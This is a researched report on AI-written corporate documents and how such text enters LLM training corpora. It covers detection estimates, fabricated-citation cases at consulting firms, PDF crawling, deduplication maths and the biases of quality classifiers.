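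The method used by Liang and colleagues misses AI text that people have edited heavily, and text from models that imitate human writing well, so they suggest treating their estimates as a lower bound. Light use of AI probably doesn't account for much of the rise. In the peer-review data, they found that proofreading with ChatGPT could not explain the increase.

The plateau may mean that companies stopped adopting AI, or that newer models stopped sounding like the old ones. The main estimates used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, as the example of AI style. Using a model from August 2024 instead gave slightly higher estimates.

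PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) gives a much larger figure, based on the distributor's own survey of nearly 1,000 communications professionals. The 57% includes anyone who uses AI for the task, even for just a headline or one paragraph, so the share of sentences written with AI could be far lower.

### Websites, filings and consultancy reports

Across the web as a whole, the estimated share of pages with AI text is still rising. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl archive for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that 29.5 percent of pages on .com addresses contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from 7.0 percent in early 2024. The share was 14.6 percent on .org and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov. Across all pages, the AI share has grown by 8.1 percentage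 points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

The .com figure is the closest available estimate for company websites, though .com also includes blogs, shops and newspapers. Small companies probably use more AI than large ones. The least-linked sites, which include many small businesses, had an AI share of 27.5 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for the most central sites. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in job advertisements from firms that rarely hire, where AI accounted for 14.1 percent of the text from firms founded after 2015 and 4.0 percent from those founded before 1980.

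The Pew Research Center's figure for the web is much lower. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on about 10 percent of .com pages in 2026. They used one of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, but did not correct for its errors.

The formula for a single word also works for the share of pages a detector flags. Pew's detector flagged 1.1 percent of .com pages in early 2021, when almost none can have contained AI text, and 9.35 percent in early 2026. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, the detector caught about 72.5 percent of fully AI-generated English text. With these numbers, the formula gives a true share of about 12 percent, which is still far below 29.5 percent.

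Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how sensitive each team made the detector. Visokay and colleagues' setting flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, about four times Pew's rate, so it probably also picks up pages with lighter AI editing. The share of .com pages written mostly by AI may therefore be closer to Pew's figure, and the share written or edited with any AI help may be closer to Visokay and colleagues' figure.

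Both figures also include pages that are older than ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, according to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods. The firm Graphite put the share at about half of newly published articles, according to a press release from Copyleaks (2026), which sells AI detectors and supplied one for the study.

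The share was much lower in financial disclosures, where AI accounted for up to 4.5 percent of new text in 2024, according to CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention*. It has probably risen since. By late 2025, ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were using AI to write first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings, as Slack-Jorgensen (2025) reported in *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*.

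The evidence for consultancy reports is only indirect. More than three quarters of the firms in a British trade body for consultants have built AI into their systems, according to Raconteur, but that figure doesn't measure how much of their text AI writes. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied financial analysts' reports, which are similar to consultancy reports. It found a stronger AI style in those that relied on the data platform FactSet after FactSet added AI tools, but the statistical evidence was weak. White papers have much the same purpose as press releases and take longer to write, so AI probably wrote at least as large a share of those published in 2026, though this is a guess.

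### References that don't exist

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

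The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report, later released its correspondence, including a journalist's enquiry that listed two books by Crawford that don't exist, one of them cited on five pages, and an apparently invented law journal article. The report also cited a real article under a false title to support a point about software design, although the article was an argument against excessive conditions on welfare. Checking only that the author and journal existed would have missed this error.

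In a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte explained that staff had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations" from a list of sources. They then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

The employment department complained that Deloitte had not told it that AI was the cause, and asked for the final payment of A$97,587 back, which Deloitte agreed to refund. The corrected report discloses the use of AI. As Deloitte described it to the department, the disclosure covers the analysis of computer code, which the department had approved, but not the work on citations.

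A second case came to light in November 2025 in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte had written a 526-page plan for staffing the health service, for nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed that some of the research papers cited in the plan don't exist. One was supposedly about the cost-effectiveness of recruiting health workers locally, according to CTV News. Martha MacLeod, an emeritus professor of nursing, confirmed to Medicine Hat News (2025) that an article listing her as a co-author did not exist.

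The provincial accounting body opened an investigation, and the province promised a strict review of AI use. Deloitte said AI did not write the report and only supported a small number of citations, according to Particle.news' *Deloitte Accused of Fake Citations in $1.6 Million Newfoundland Health Report*.

Deloitte maintained in both countries that the errors did not affect its findings. This is hard to accept for the Canadian report, which drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from made-up papers, according to Fortune (2025). Those conclusions need other evidence, unless they never depended on the citations.

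In October 2025, KPMG, another large consulting firm, published a report on AI agents that made false claims about how the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London used AI. All four disputed the claims, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, found the errors, and the Financial Times verified them. GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

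KPMG removed the report and said it expects staff to check AI output. According to Going Concern, GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agents, and that the tool added agents to stories that didn't involve them. If so, the errors all supported the message of a report meant to sell AI advice, which makes them worse than random mistakes. A model trained on the report could learn false claims about how these organisations use AI.

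GPTZero also found invented references in four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026, according to the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). The OECD page's summary is weak evidence because it is labelled as AI-generated.

These cases don't show how common invented references are. They were discovered because the reports were prominent and somebody checked the footnotes. Few readers of a small vendor's white paper have a reason to check its footnotes.

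### Wording and facts

Using AI does not necessarily make a document less accurate. If a company gives a model the correct sales figures and asks for three paragraphs, the model can reproduce them unchanged. Evidence from earnings calls, in which managers present results to investors, is fairly reassuring. Irons found in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* that AI-like text became more common in managers' prepared remarks but not in their answers to questions, as one would expect if they use AI for drafting.

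*More Than Human*, a study of calls from 2015 to 2024, links AI wording to smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less AI wording. This is only a correlation, and companies that communicate well may have adopted AI sooner.

Rewording can still lose information. Esade's *When AI writes risk* warns that AI drafts of companies' risk statements can be fluent but less sensitive to changes in the business. A reader learns less from such a draft, even if every sentence is true.

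New errors appear when the model adds its own facts or sources, which can happen during a task that sounds like editing. Deloitte's Australian staff described their use of AI as publishing work. Completing a citation, unlike formatting one, requires new information, and a model that lacks a title or page number may make one up. Even the shortened court summary contained errors, though the model had started from a summary that staff had prepared.

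The share of AI-written text in a set of documents is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy. AI could write every sentence of a press release from a correct fact sheet without adding an error. If Deloitte's account of the Newfoundland plan is right, AI contributed only a few citations to its 526 pages. A filter that removed AI-sounding text would discard the accurate press release and keep the plan. The AI share may matter for other reasons, such as how quality classifiers score AI text or what happens when models train repeatedly on the output of other models.

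## How corporate documents reach training corpora, and in what amounts

A corporate document can affect a model only if a crawler finds it, software can extract its text and no filter removes it. Outsiders can follow these steps only for open corpora. Soldaini and colleagues note that developers of proprietary models disclose little or nothing about their training data, sometimes not even its size. In their Dolma corpus, 81 percent of the tokens come from Common Crawl's web pages, so ordinary web pages are probably the main route for company text too.

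### Web pages

The oldest detailed counts are for C4, a corpus that Google made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ranks C4's websites by number of tokens, and patents.google.com is the largest. Companies file most patents, so C4's biggest source is mostly corporate text, though unusually formal. The top 25 also includes Scribd, a document library, and Fool.com, an investment advice site.

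The Washington Post (2023) sorted about 10 million of C4's 15 million websites by industry. Business and industrial sites were the largest category, with 16 percent of the categorised tokens. This category is a poor match for corporate grey literature because it includes investment advice and city statistics but leaves out software companies such as Microsoft, whose documentation is under technology (another 15 percent).

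The top ten business sites in C4 include Marketwired and PRWeb, which distribute press releases, Constant Contact, which hosts marketing emails, and sec.gov, which publishes the filings that companies make to the US securities regulator. No single site supplies much of the text. The regulator's site ranked 39th overall with only 36 million tokens, or 0.02 percent of C4, according to CryptoSlate.

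Most corporate text must therefore come from a very large number of small sites. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) had people label samples of the websites behind C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb. News outlets made up half of the largest sites but only 5 percent of randomly chosen ones. Of the randomly chosen sites, 71 percent belonged to an organisation or a private person and 11 percent were online shops. They estimate that organisational and personal sites supply 46 to 57 percent of the tokens in the three corpora, and shops 18 to 33 percent. These groups overlap, and the first also includes churches and charities. The margins of error for shops are about as large as the estimates.

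The best count of commercial text so far comes from *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025), which sorts pages by register, or type of writing. It gives token counts for the English part of HPLT v2, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The register that covers advertisements and commercial sites has about 421 billion tokens, roughly 15 percent of the approximately 2,849 billion in the nine main registers.

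That percentage needs care because the classifier can give a document several registers or none, so the nine counts don't add up to the size of the corpus. One subregister, for descriptions of a thing or a person, has more tokens (781 billion) than the main register it belongs to (695 billion). The classifier also probably labels a white paper that mostly explains a technology as informational description, and a vendor's installation guide as instructions. The 421 billion tokens therefore cover text that sounds promotional and leave out an unknown amount of neutral-sounding company text. The similarity to the Post's 16 percent is mostly a coincidence, since the Post counted by industry.

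Classifying documents by type makes better counts possible. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens in which every document is labeled by type of web page. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig, Lo and colleagues sorted 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, and found that the two were only weakly related. The strength of the relationship was 0.10 on a scale from 0, where topic gives no information about format, to 1, where topic determines format. Automatic clustering also mostly grouped documents by topic, so a builder who wants to find commercial pages has to sort by format.

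### Press releases and their copies

Nobody seems to have counted the press releases in an open corpus, but the Post's ranking gives a rough upper limit for Marketwired and PRWeb. Both rank below sec.gov on its list of business sites, so each had at most about 36 million tokens in C4. If a release has around 700 tokens, each service had no more than about 50,000 releases in the corpus.

Copies of press releases on other sites are harder to find. Yahoo Finance, which is also among the Post's top ten business sites, republishes releases alongside its own journalism, and a count by web address can't distinguish the two. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each page one label for the site and another for the document. A release on Yahoo Finance is then a press release on a financial data platform. Applying both labels to a whole corpus would show how much of what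 looks like news or market data came from a company's press office.

### PDF files

Most white papers are PDFs, which corpus builders largely ignored until 2025. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes the first very large open corpus made only of PDFs. They are about 0.6 percent of the files in Common Crawl, but they yielded about 3 trillion tokens because they tend to be long and dense. About 1.2 trillion of these tokens are English, roughly a twelfth of the 15 trillion in FineWeb, the same company's corpus of web pages. Developers have begun to use the PDF corpus. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, lists the Italian part of it among its model's training data.

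Common Crawl stored only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file until March 2025, when it raised the limit to five mebibytes. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) measured the effect of these limits for the Common Crawl Foundation, using 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which complete versions exist. The old limit truncated 23 percent of the files, whose complete versions held 63 percent of the text. The new limit would still truncate files that hold 30 percent of the text.

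A PDF that has been cut short usually loses much more than its last pages, because the instructions for assembling the document are often at the end of the file. One common program could not open 97 percent of the shortened files and recovered only 1.4 percent of the text. Another opened nearly all of them but found no text in 72 percent, and it recovered 11.4 percent of the text.

Foppiano notes that images and fonts take up most of the space in a PDF, so a ten-page brochure full of photographs can exceed the size limit when a plain 60-page report does not. Marketing documents tend to contain many photographs, and older corpora built from Common Crawl probably missed many of the most heavily illustrated white papers for this reason alone. Slide decks contribute little text for their number, since files made with PowerPoint were 2.2 percent of the documents but 0.8 percent of the tokens.

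Hugging Face recovered some of the missing text by downloading truncated files again from their original addresses. It got 137 million usable PDFs from 303 million candidates, and many of the older links were dead. A white paper is likely to be gone if the company that published it has since closed or rebuilt its website.

Nobody has published the share of company documents in FinePDFs, and it is hard to estimate from web addresses, because the same host can hold a small firm's product sheet and a local choir's newsletter. The most common English sources include Amazon's and Google's cloud storage and the hosting services of GoDaddy, Squarespace and Shopify, along with government sites and scientific publishers.

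Hugging Face's cleaning removed further clues by deleting lines that recur at the top or bottom of pages, including company names. It also dropped text found inside pictures if less than 80 percent of the characters were letters, because chart labels are noise without the chart. A survey report can therefore keep the claim that "most executives" plan to buy AI but lose the numbers behind it. A light filter aimed at spam then removed 14 percent of the English files. Its instructions gave the lowest score to "promotional material with no educational value", so it probably removed some brochures too.

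### Reports behind forms and paywalls

Many vendors ask for an email address before providing a white paper, and firms such as Gartner and Forrester sell much of their research to subscribers. Crawlers don't fill in contact forms or pay for subscriptions, so open corpora should contain few of these documents directly.

Paywalls bias the selection of analyst research available for training. A vendor that commissions a study usually wants to give it away, as Microsoft did with the one it commissioned from Forrester. Research that clients pay to read has to be useful to buyers, and it stays behind the paywall. A vendor may also buy the right to share an analyst's report, but it has no reason to share one that ranks its product last. The free part of an analyst firm's work is therefore probably more favourable to vendors than the whole, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

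Some gated text still reaches training corpora. Scribd, which charges for access, was the third-largest site in C4, and the Post found at least 28 sites in C4 that the US government had identified as markets for pirated or counterfeit goods. Longpre and colleagues estimate that sites with a paywall supplied 4 percent of C4's tokens and 11 percent of Dolma's, though many of these sites are presumably newspapers. More often, a gated report's findings probably reach a corpus through a press release or news story that repeats the most striking number without describing the method. Developers can also buy licences for closed archives, but they rarely disclose what they have bought.

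### Who lets the crawlers in

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. Obeying it is voluntary, though most large AI developers say they do. Longpre and colleagues tracked these files for 14,000 websites. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens from sites that fully blocked at least one major AI or archive crawler rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent in three training corpora. Among the largest sites, news outlets changed the most, with the share of news tokens from sites that blocked a crawler rising from 3 percent in 2023 to nearly 45 percent a year later.

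Blocking continued to spread after that. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable with 710 it considers sources of misinformation. The share of reliable sites that blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites that did so stayed below 10 percent. Between 40 and 50 percent of the reliable sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, the one that matters most for open corpora.

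Neither study measured company websites separately. The closest evidence is a random sample by Longpre and colleagues, in which organisations and individuals ran most of the sites. Only 3.4 percent of the sampled sites blocked AI crawlers completely, compared with 26.5 percent of the largest sites. The researchers expect crawls that respect robots.txt to shift from news and forums towards organisations' websites and online shops.

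Losing news text raises corporate text's overall share only modestly, but it can greatly increase the amount of corporate text relative to news. Suppose a new crawl would have been 20 percent news and 15 percent corporate text, but 45 percent of the news disappears. Corporate text rises from 15 to 16.5 percent of what remains, and from 75 to 136 tokens for every 100 news tokens.

Blocking also doesn't remove pages that crawlers have already collected. Many of the snapshots behind Olmo 3 are from before anyone blocked AI crawlers, so a model still has plenty of journalism about older subjects. The gap is largest for recent subjects. Companies began to sell AI agents widely only after newspapers had started to close their sites, so a crawl that obeys robots.txt will have the launch announcements but less of the critical reporting. Developers that license news archives can fill this gap, but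 builders of open corpora mostly can't.

Many companies want AI systems to read what they publish. Generative engine optimisation is the marketing term for writing and arranging web pages so that AI assistants will find and quote them. Its most direct effect is on search. When an assistant looks something up, it reads the page at that moment, so a vendor can check within days whether the answer mentions its product. If the vendor deletes the page, the effect soon disappears.

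Training is much slower and harder to influence than AI search. A page has to get through every step from the crawl to the final training mix, and any effect appears only in a later model, where the vendor can hardly trace it to one document. The two routes can also have separate crawlers. Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages during a conversation, so a site can admit one and block the other. Evidence that a marketing technique works in AI search therefore doesn't show that it changes what models learn, but pages written for AI search do add to the supply available to the next crawl.

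### Copies and rewrites

Deduplication should stop a company from multiplying its influence by publishing the same text many times. It works well against exact copies but hardly at all against rewrites.

The usual method, MinHash, compares documents by their short word sequences. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), these are sequences of five words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is

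$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

or the number of sequences they share divided by the number in either. Calculating this for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so the software estimates it. A hash function gives each sequence a number that is effectively random, and the software records the lowest number in each document. Two documents have the same lowest number with probability *s*, because any sequence in the combined set is equally likely to have it and a fraction *s* of them are in both documents.

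Penedo and colleagues repeat this with 112 hash functions, which they divide into 14 bands of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. The chance of agreement is *s*⁸ in a given band, so the chance of catching the pair is

$$P(s) = 1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

This is 77 percent for *s* = 0.75 and only 5 percent for *s* = 0.5. Other corpora use different settings, which give a similar pattern:

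| Corpus | Bands × hashes | *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.75 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 14 × 8 | over 99.9% | 77% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 | 26 × 11 | over 99.9% | 67% | 1% |
| FinePDFs | 32 × 10 | over 99.9% | 84% | 3% |

The Olmo team also calculated the exact similarity of each pair that MinHash flagged, with a target of 0.80, so its true detection rates for less similar pairs are even lower. Many more hashes don't help catch rewrites either. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses 9,000 hashes per document, which catch 99.4 percent of pairs at a similarity of 0.8 and 76 percent at 0.75, but the rate falls even faster below that.

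Similarity drops quickly when someone edits a text, because each word belongs to five different five-word sequences. A 500-word press release has 496 of these sequences. If an editor changes one word in 50, about 446 sequences survive, the similarity is 0.82, and FineWeb's settings catch the pair about 95 percent of the time. If the editor changes one word in ten, only about half of the sequences survive, the similarity falls to 0.33, and the settings catch the pair 0.2 percent of the time, although any reader would see that the two texts are the same release.

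Deduplication can miss a press release that a news site reprints word for word if the site also adds text. With 300 added words, the similarity to the original is 0.62 and the chance of a match is just over a quarter. Olmo 3's later search for long repeated passages may still catch the copy. FineWeb also groups documents in chains, so if a third version matches both the original and the copy, it keeps only one of the three.

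The number of copies left in a corpus depends partly on whether builders search all of it at once or in separate parts. *Olmo 3* describes removing exact copies from the whole pool but searching for near-copies separately in 32 parts. Five hundred exact copies of a release would be reduced to one, while 500 near-copies spread across all the parts could leave 32. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a rebuild of RefinedWeb that searched for near-copies separately in 16 parts. A later search of the whole rebuilt dataset found that 45 percent of the remaining documents could still be removed as duplicates.

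Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies within each of FineWeb's 96 snapshots separately, so a release that stayed online for years could survive once in every snapshot that captured it. They had first tried removing near-copies across all snapshots, working backwards from the newest, but that left 4 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion and hardly improved the models they trained. In one 2013 snapshot, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many crawls, so removing copies across snapshots deletes them from the older ones and leaves the advertisements that appeared only once.

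Some corpus builders remove duplicates but then give more weight to documents that were widely copied. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one document from each group of near-copies and gives it a higher optional sampling weight if the group was large, up to a limit meant to exclude spam. As with K2-V2's repetition rule, a press release that many sites reprint can regain some of the influence it lost to deduplication.

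Deduplication counts each rewrite of a text as a separate document. The trade journalists who repeated the MIT Sloan paper's false ransomware figure wrote their own sentences around it, so MinHash would not have matched their articles as duplicates. Writing fifty versions of an announcement used to take a press office weeks. With AI it takes minutes, and a company can send a different version to every trade site it wants to reach.

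## What quality classifiers reward

A rewritten press release that gets past deduplication still has to score well on a quality classifier. These classifiers are small models that score a document from its text alone, and developers train them in one of two main ways.

### Resemblance and ratings

OpenAI used the older design for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). As examples of good text, they took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For comparison, they took 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart by the words and phrases in each document.

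The classifier has a weight *w* for each phrase, positive if the phrase is more typical of the reference set and negative if it is more typical of random pages. If *c* measures how often the phrase occurs in a document and *b* is a constant, the document's score is

$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k w_k c_k)}}$$

A document scores 0.5 if the sum in the exponent is zero, and phrases that add 1 to the sum raise the score to 0.73. The rebuilt filter correctly sorted 91.7 percent of new text into reference documents and random pages.

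Truth affects this score only if true and false documents use different words. Changing "AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks" to "AI drove 8 percent of ransomware attacks" leaves nearly every other phrase in the article unchanged.

The DataComp-LM project (DCLM) used the same design in 2024 with a different reference set. According to Wettig and colleagues, that set consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The classifier works with words and pairs of words, so a page scores well if its wording resembles a chatbot conversation.

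FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from Hugging Face's FineWeb corpus, is the best-known example of the newer design. Its builders had Meta's large language model Llama-3-70B rate the educational value of a sample of web pages. Running that model on every page would have cost far too much, so they trained a much smaller one, with 110 million parameters, to predict the ratings. They then ran the smaller model over the whole corpus and kept the pages that scored above a threshold.

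A large model might give a page a lower rating for an error it can detect, but the builders asked it to rate educational value, and it can't check a new statistic from a company's own survey. The small model is then trained to reproduce those ratings with far less knowledge of the world. Some other filters do use a large model's ratings of factuality, as Wettig and colleagues note, but a model given only the page can't check new claims either.

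### A test on news sites

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the GPT-3 filter, now six years old, favors articles from factually reliable news outlets. They used a rebuilt version of the filter to score 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no detectable difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085).

The samples were large, so the result doesn't just reflect a study that was too small. If the test covered all 17,600 articles, a p-value of 0.085 means that the two distributions of scores were so close that, at any cutoff, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would have differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

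The reliability ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish many accurate articles, so the two sets probably differed less in accuracy than in their ratings. The filter may also improve accuracy indirectly by removing spam. But among professional-looking articles of the same type, the score was almost useless for predicting the outlet's reliability. Telling a sound white paper from a misleading one is a similar problem.

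Gururangan and colleagues analysed 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers to find out what did affect the score. Each doubling of a piece's length raised the score by about 9 percentage points, and the presence of words such as "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5 points. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. All these features together explained only a third of the variation in scores.

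If the effect of length were the same for company documents, a 3,000-word white paper would score about 26 points higher than a 375-word press release on the same subject. Avoiding "we" and "you", as many white papers do, would add a few more points.

Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher on average, though each effect was small. A doubling of local home values, for instance, was associated with a score one point higher. One possible reason is that these schools have more resources for writing and editing, as large companies do.

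The filter's scores also had little to do with human judgments of quality. In 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the correlation between the examiners' grades and the filter's scores was 0.12. The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate how good products are scored much higher than essays on any other question. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which often included personal experiences, were among the lowest. Poems and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored lower than fan fiction.

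### Organisations and individuals

Organisations' pages score slightly lower on average than individuals' pages, although these results might suggest the opposite for companies, which can afford editors and usually write impersonally. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, and used that page to work out whether an organisation or an individual ran the site. It then ran another page from each site through six quality filters, including the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, and through four programs that detect whether a page is in English.

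All ten filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The difference was sometimes small. For example, the rules DeepMind used for Gopher, which check things like length and repetition, removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'.

One reason is that many organisations run shops, whose pages are often little more than product names and specifications. The Gopher rules removed 40 percent of pages from sites about online shopping, compared with about 20 percent for financial services and 21 percent for technology and business solutions. Organisations also did worse than individuals within the same topic on nearly every filter, so topic is only part of the explanation. Their pages were shorter and more repetitive, and contained more "words" without any letters.

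White papers have few of these faults. They are long and mostly in full sentences, and many of the firms that write them are in fields that score well. Lucy and colleagues found that 17 percent of pages from software and data sites scored in the top tenth of all pages on the rebuilt GPT-3 filter. Digital marketing sites did worse, with 16 percent of their pages in the bottom tenth on a filter trained to recognise Wikipedia articles.

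Filters also tend to favour standard English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. The mainstream texts were about 50 percent longer on average, which may account for part of the difference. Company documents are nearly always written in mainstream English, so they would benefit from this preference.

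### Press releases and product pages

Wettig and colleagues measured how the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers change the mix of page formats. They used each classifier to select the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens from 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. Their format category for organisations' news includes press releases, company blog posts and announcements from universities, government agencies and charities.

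They also looked for the mix of formats that would most improve performance on MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. They used 512 very small models for this, much as the Olmo team did. The table gives each format's share of the tokens.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | Mix tuned to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
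| Organisations' news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Journalists' news articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 16.9% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 20.3% |

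Both classifiers reduce the share of product pages by well over half, which is good evidence that they remove a lot of plain sales text. They differ much more on press releases. FineWeb-Edu cuts the share of organisations' news by about a quarter, and DCLM by more than four fifths.

FineWeb-Edu also keeps organisations' news and journalism at about the same rate. Before filtering, there were 38 tokens of organisations' news for every 100 tokens of journalists' articles. Afterwards there were 39 with FineWeb-Edu and 15 with DCLM. FineWeb-Edu's result makes sense because its classifier was trained on educational value, and a press release that explains a new battery can teach a reader as much about batteries as a newspaper article does. The journalist may have asked an outside expert whether the battery works, but that adds little to the article's educational value.

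DCLM's results fit its reference set. Comment sections gain share, and question-and-answer forums rise from 0.8 to 2.6 percent. Both contain the kind of exchange found in chatbot conversations, whereas press releases are one-sided announcements.

Wettig and colleagues then tested how much of each classifier's benefit comes from choosing the right kinds of page. They trained a model on the same mix of topics and formats that a classifier had produced, but picked the pages of each kind at random. This recovered 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's improvement in average test scores but only 35 percent of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu therefore works mostly by favouring certain kinds of page, whereas DCLM's benefit depends more on which pages it picks within each kind.

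Changing the mix of topics and formats can work as well as filtering for quality. Models trained on the unfiltered text averaged 51.6 percent on nine tests. Adjusting the mix without a quality classifier raised this to 54.6 percent, slightly above the 54.2 percent from filtering with FineWeb-Edu alone. Combining the two gave 56.2 percent. Filtering with DCLM gave 55.1 percent alone and 56.1 percent with the adjusted mix.

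The mix tuned to the tests contained less than a fifth of the original share of organisations' news, so a model can do better on these tests with far fewer press releases. This doesn't show that press releases do harm, because the same mix had more than five times the original share of tutorials and six times the share of academic writing, and the improvement may have come from those. The models were also small, with about 1.4 billion parameters, and none of the nine tests measures whether a model repeats false claims about companies or their products.

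The best mix also depends on the test. Organisations' news fell to 0.7 percent of the mix when Wettig and colleagues tuned the formats to MMLU alone, but only to 2.2 percent when they tuned them to HellaSwag alone. In this sense, press releases are better training data for commonsense reasoning than for exam questions, though neither result depends on whether their claims are true.

### Promotional pages among the best-scoring text

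A format label such as "product page" doesn't show how promotional a page is. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *PROPELLA-1*, describe models that label each document on 18 properties. One of these is commercial bias, which has five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| None | No commercial influence | Academic papers |
| Minimal | Mentions products but stays objective | Balanced product reviews |
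| Moderate | Mixes useful information with promotion | Company blogs with useful information |
| Heavy | Mainly promotional, with some information | Marketing articles disguised as information |
| Pure marketing | No real information beyond the promotion | Sales pages |

Idahl and colleagues used these labels to check Nemotron-CC, a web corpus that the chipmaker Nvidia had sorted into five quality tiers using a combination of classifiers. They labelled 10,000 documents from each tier. Higher tiers had better writing and more information on average, but even the top tier contained documents with heavy commercial bias or pure marketing. A single quality score can hide this because a well-written, informative page can still be an advertisement.

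No person checked these labels at scale. Large commercial models labelled nearly all the training examples, and Idahl and colleagues tested their own models by comparing the models' labels with those of Gemini 3 Pro, another large model, on 3,000 documents. Their best model's overall agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. They acknowledge that models may make the same mistakes, in which case high agreement would be weak evidence that the labels are right. Still, a page has to be fairly blatant to count as pure marketing, so errors are unlikely to explain all the promotional documents in the top tier.

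The opposite error is probably more common with white papers. The scale's main indicators are all visible in the text. They are promotional language, an intention to sell, missing alternatives or drawbacks, and calls to buy. A calm report that mentions a few drawbacks could plausibly get a "minimal" label even if the company had left less favourable surveys unpublished. A low commercial bias label therefore shows that a document doesn't read like an advertisement, but its findings may still be unsound.

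Even using all 18 labels together wouldn't solve this, because none measures factual accuracy. The quality label comes closest, since its rubric includes "questionable information" as a sign of poor quality, but the rubric is mostly about grammar, organisation and usefulness.

### Where white papers fit

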